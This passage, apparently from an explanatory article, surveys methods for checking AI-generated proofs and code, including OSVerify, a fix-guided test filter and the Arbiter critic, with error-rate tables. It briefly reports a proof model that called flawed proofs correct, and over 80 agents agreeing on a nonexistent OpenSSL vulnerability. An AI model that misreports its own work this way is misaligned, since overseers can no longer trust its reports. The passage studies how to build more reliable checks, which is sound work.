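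This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Its main weakness is that if the verifier never notices a flaw, the procedure labels the proof as perfect, and the next verifier learns to pass that kind of flaw.

#### Searching until a proof passes 64 checks

The proof-writing model also learned to assess its own work, because it had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Proof quality determines 76% of its reward, and self-assessment quality determines the other 24%. For a worthless proof, the model receives a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong and 0 if it calls the proof perfect.

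For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it picks the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report problems. It then writes a revised proof for each pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

According to expert graders, this search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

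Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks rejects many perfect proofs even if the false-alarm rate is low. But each round can produce 512 revised proofs, and only one has to pass, so a false alarm mostly wastes computing time. The same rule would be much harsher on a person who submits a single proof.

### Confirming objections before rejecting the work

OSVerify separates finding errors in a solution from confirming them. One model splits the solution into halves and quarters and looks for errors in the whole and in each part, with the full solution always in view. A second model, the validator, then judges each reported error 16 times. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and the system rejects the solution if this score reaches a cut-off.

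Nie and colleagues compared this with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of flawed solutions each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Test | Flawed and sound solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
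| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Every column has the same limit on false alarms, so the gains over voting come from catching more flaws. Adding votes did not have this effect on Putnam100, where the share of flaws caught stayed at about 40% when the number of votes went from 16 to 64. Rejecting a solution after any negative vote was worse, and exceeded even a 10% limit on false alarms on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

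These results are promising but uncertain. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same solutions they tested on, and with so few sound solutions, a 5% limit allows only one or two false alarms. The 90% figure is the most doubtful. In Putnam100, the sound solutions are official and the flawed ones come from AI models, so a validator trained on similar material may have partly learned to recognise who wrote a solution. In Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote all the solutions, the training did not help. Nie and colleagues instead attribute this to the untrained validator already confirming nearly every flaw the first model found.

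A team using such a system has to choose the cut-off in advance, but it needs only sound work to do so. Nie and colleagues took 100 other sound Putnam solutions and picked a cut-off that rejected at most one of them. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, there would be only about a 4% chance of rejecting one or none. On the test solutions, OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 sound ones and 45 of the 58 flawed ones. Voting caught none of the flawed ones under the same limit. At least two of the 100 sound solutions had received 16 negative votes out of 16, so even requiring a unanimous vote for rejection would have broken the limit.

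### Testing the critic's own fix

When a critic objects to a program and proposes a fix, a computer can run both versions. Jin and Chen built their Fix-guided Verification Filter on this idea in 2026. It uses the tests that came with each task and additional tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. The outcome decides whether the objection stands:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
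|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Overrules the objection |
| Passes | Fails | Overrules the objection |
| Fails | Passes | Upholds the objection |
| Fails | Fails | Returns to the original tests and asks the critic again, up to twice |

If the last case is still unresolved, the objection stands. An objection based on a hallucinated flaw usually fails this test because the "fix" changes nothing or breaks something.

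Jin and Chen applied the filter to five models, using the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix. Averaged across the models, the error rates changed as follows:

| Collection | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

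False alarms fell by more than half in every collection, and misses rose only slightly. On HumanEval, these averages correspond to a rise in *d'* from about 1.7 to 2.7, so the filter did much more than raise the threshold. (Gemini's miss rate fell slightly on two collections. A filter that only removes objections cannot cause that, so the before and after figures probably come from separate runs.)

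The improvement came from the tests, however, and a team with tests this good could run them without a critic. The experiment therefore shows what the filter can do under nearly ideal conditions. The filter would probably help less in a project with weak tests, where a buggy program and its repaired version might both pass.

The filter also cannot be used on work that a computer can't run, such as an essay or an ordinary written proof. Even for code, tests reveal only some kinds of flaws. For example, a critic might correctly object that a login page stores passwords in plain text. The fixed page logs users in exactly as before, so both versions pass the same tests and the filter rejects the objection.

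### True objections that are hard to prove

Arbiter goes further and must support each rejection with its own evidence, an input that makes the program fail. Correctly rejecting a faulty program without a usable input earns only 0.05 out of 1.00, while an input that breaks the program earns another 0.75. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00.

Training with this reward led Arbiter to reject fewer correct programs and accept fewer flawed ones. On the harder problems, the share of correct programs it accepted rose from 61% to 67%, so it still rejected a third of them. Of the programs it accepted, 83% were correct, up from 59%.

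Sometimes the evidence showed that the official tests were wrong. One program had a perfect official score but contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of a group's size. Arbiter created an input that put all 200,000 of the problem's cows in one group, which made the program take 40 billion steps and exceed its time limit. Without that input, an evaluator would have recorded the objection as a false alarm.

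Requiring proof can also filter out correct diagnoses. Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers check 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Where Arbiter supplied an input and the program could run, the input worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A filter that required a working input would have discarded 28% of those correct diagnoses.

Whether that is acceptable depends again on the base rate of flaws and on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Take the earlier critic, which raises 90 correct objections and 270 false alarms among 1,000 programs, 10% of them faulty. If a filter required a working input and the same 28% loss applied, it would discard about 26 correct objections. It would also discard essentially all of the false alarms, because no valid input can break a correct program. The filter would be worthwhile unless a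 miss did more harm than about ten false alarms, as missing a flaw that corrupts customer records easily could. A sensible compromise is to require proof for minor claims and let a person see serious ones without it.

Filters that rely on a model's judgement also discard good objections. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several on warnings from an industrial code-checking tool. The best was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect, so the paper recommends keeping some manual review. *ConceptRM* (2026) describes a filter for AI-written review comments. It treats blocking a good comment as much worse than letting a poor one through, so it measures how many poor comments a filter blocks for each percentage point of good comments lost.

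### Who checks the checker

A model that checks a critic can repeat the critic's mistakes, and adding more models does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that unanimously agreed there was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of the agents were assigned to attack such claims. The vulnerability did not exist, and a single practical test refuted the claim.

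Checking one specific claim seems easier for a model than judging a whole piece of work. On FirstProof-Eval, Nie and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 when gpt-oss-120b judged entire solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual error claims. The comparison isn't exact, because humans labeled which solutions were right, while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled which claims were. Still, it gives some reason to expect a second check to be more reliable than the first.

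The chain of checkers has to end with something like a test run, a calculation or an expert, rather than another model's opinion. Even these can fail. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that mature proof-checking programs have had bugs that let invalid proofs through, and argues that each layer of checking can make failure less likely but can't rule it out.

A team can check its filter by having people review a random sample of the objections the filter discards. If none of 60 sampled objections is correct, the true share of correct objections among those discarded is probably below 5%. Even so, a filter that discards 10,000 objections a year could be discarding nearly 500 correct ones.
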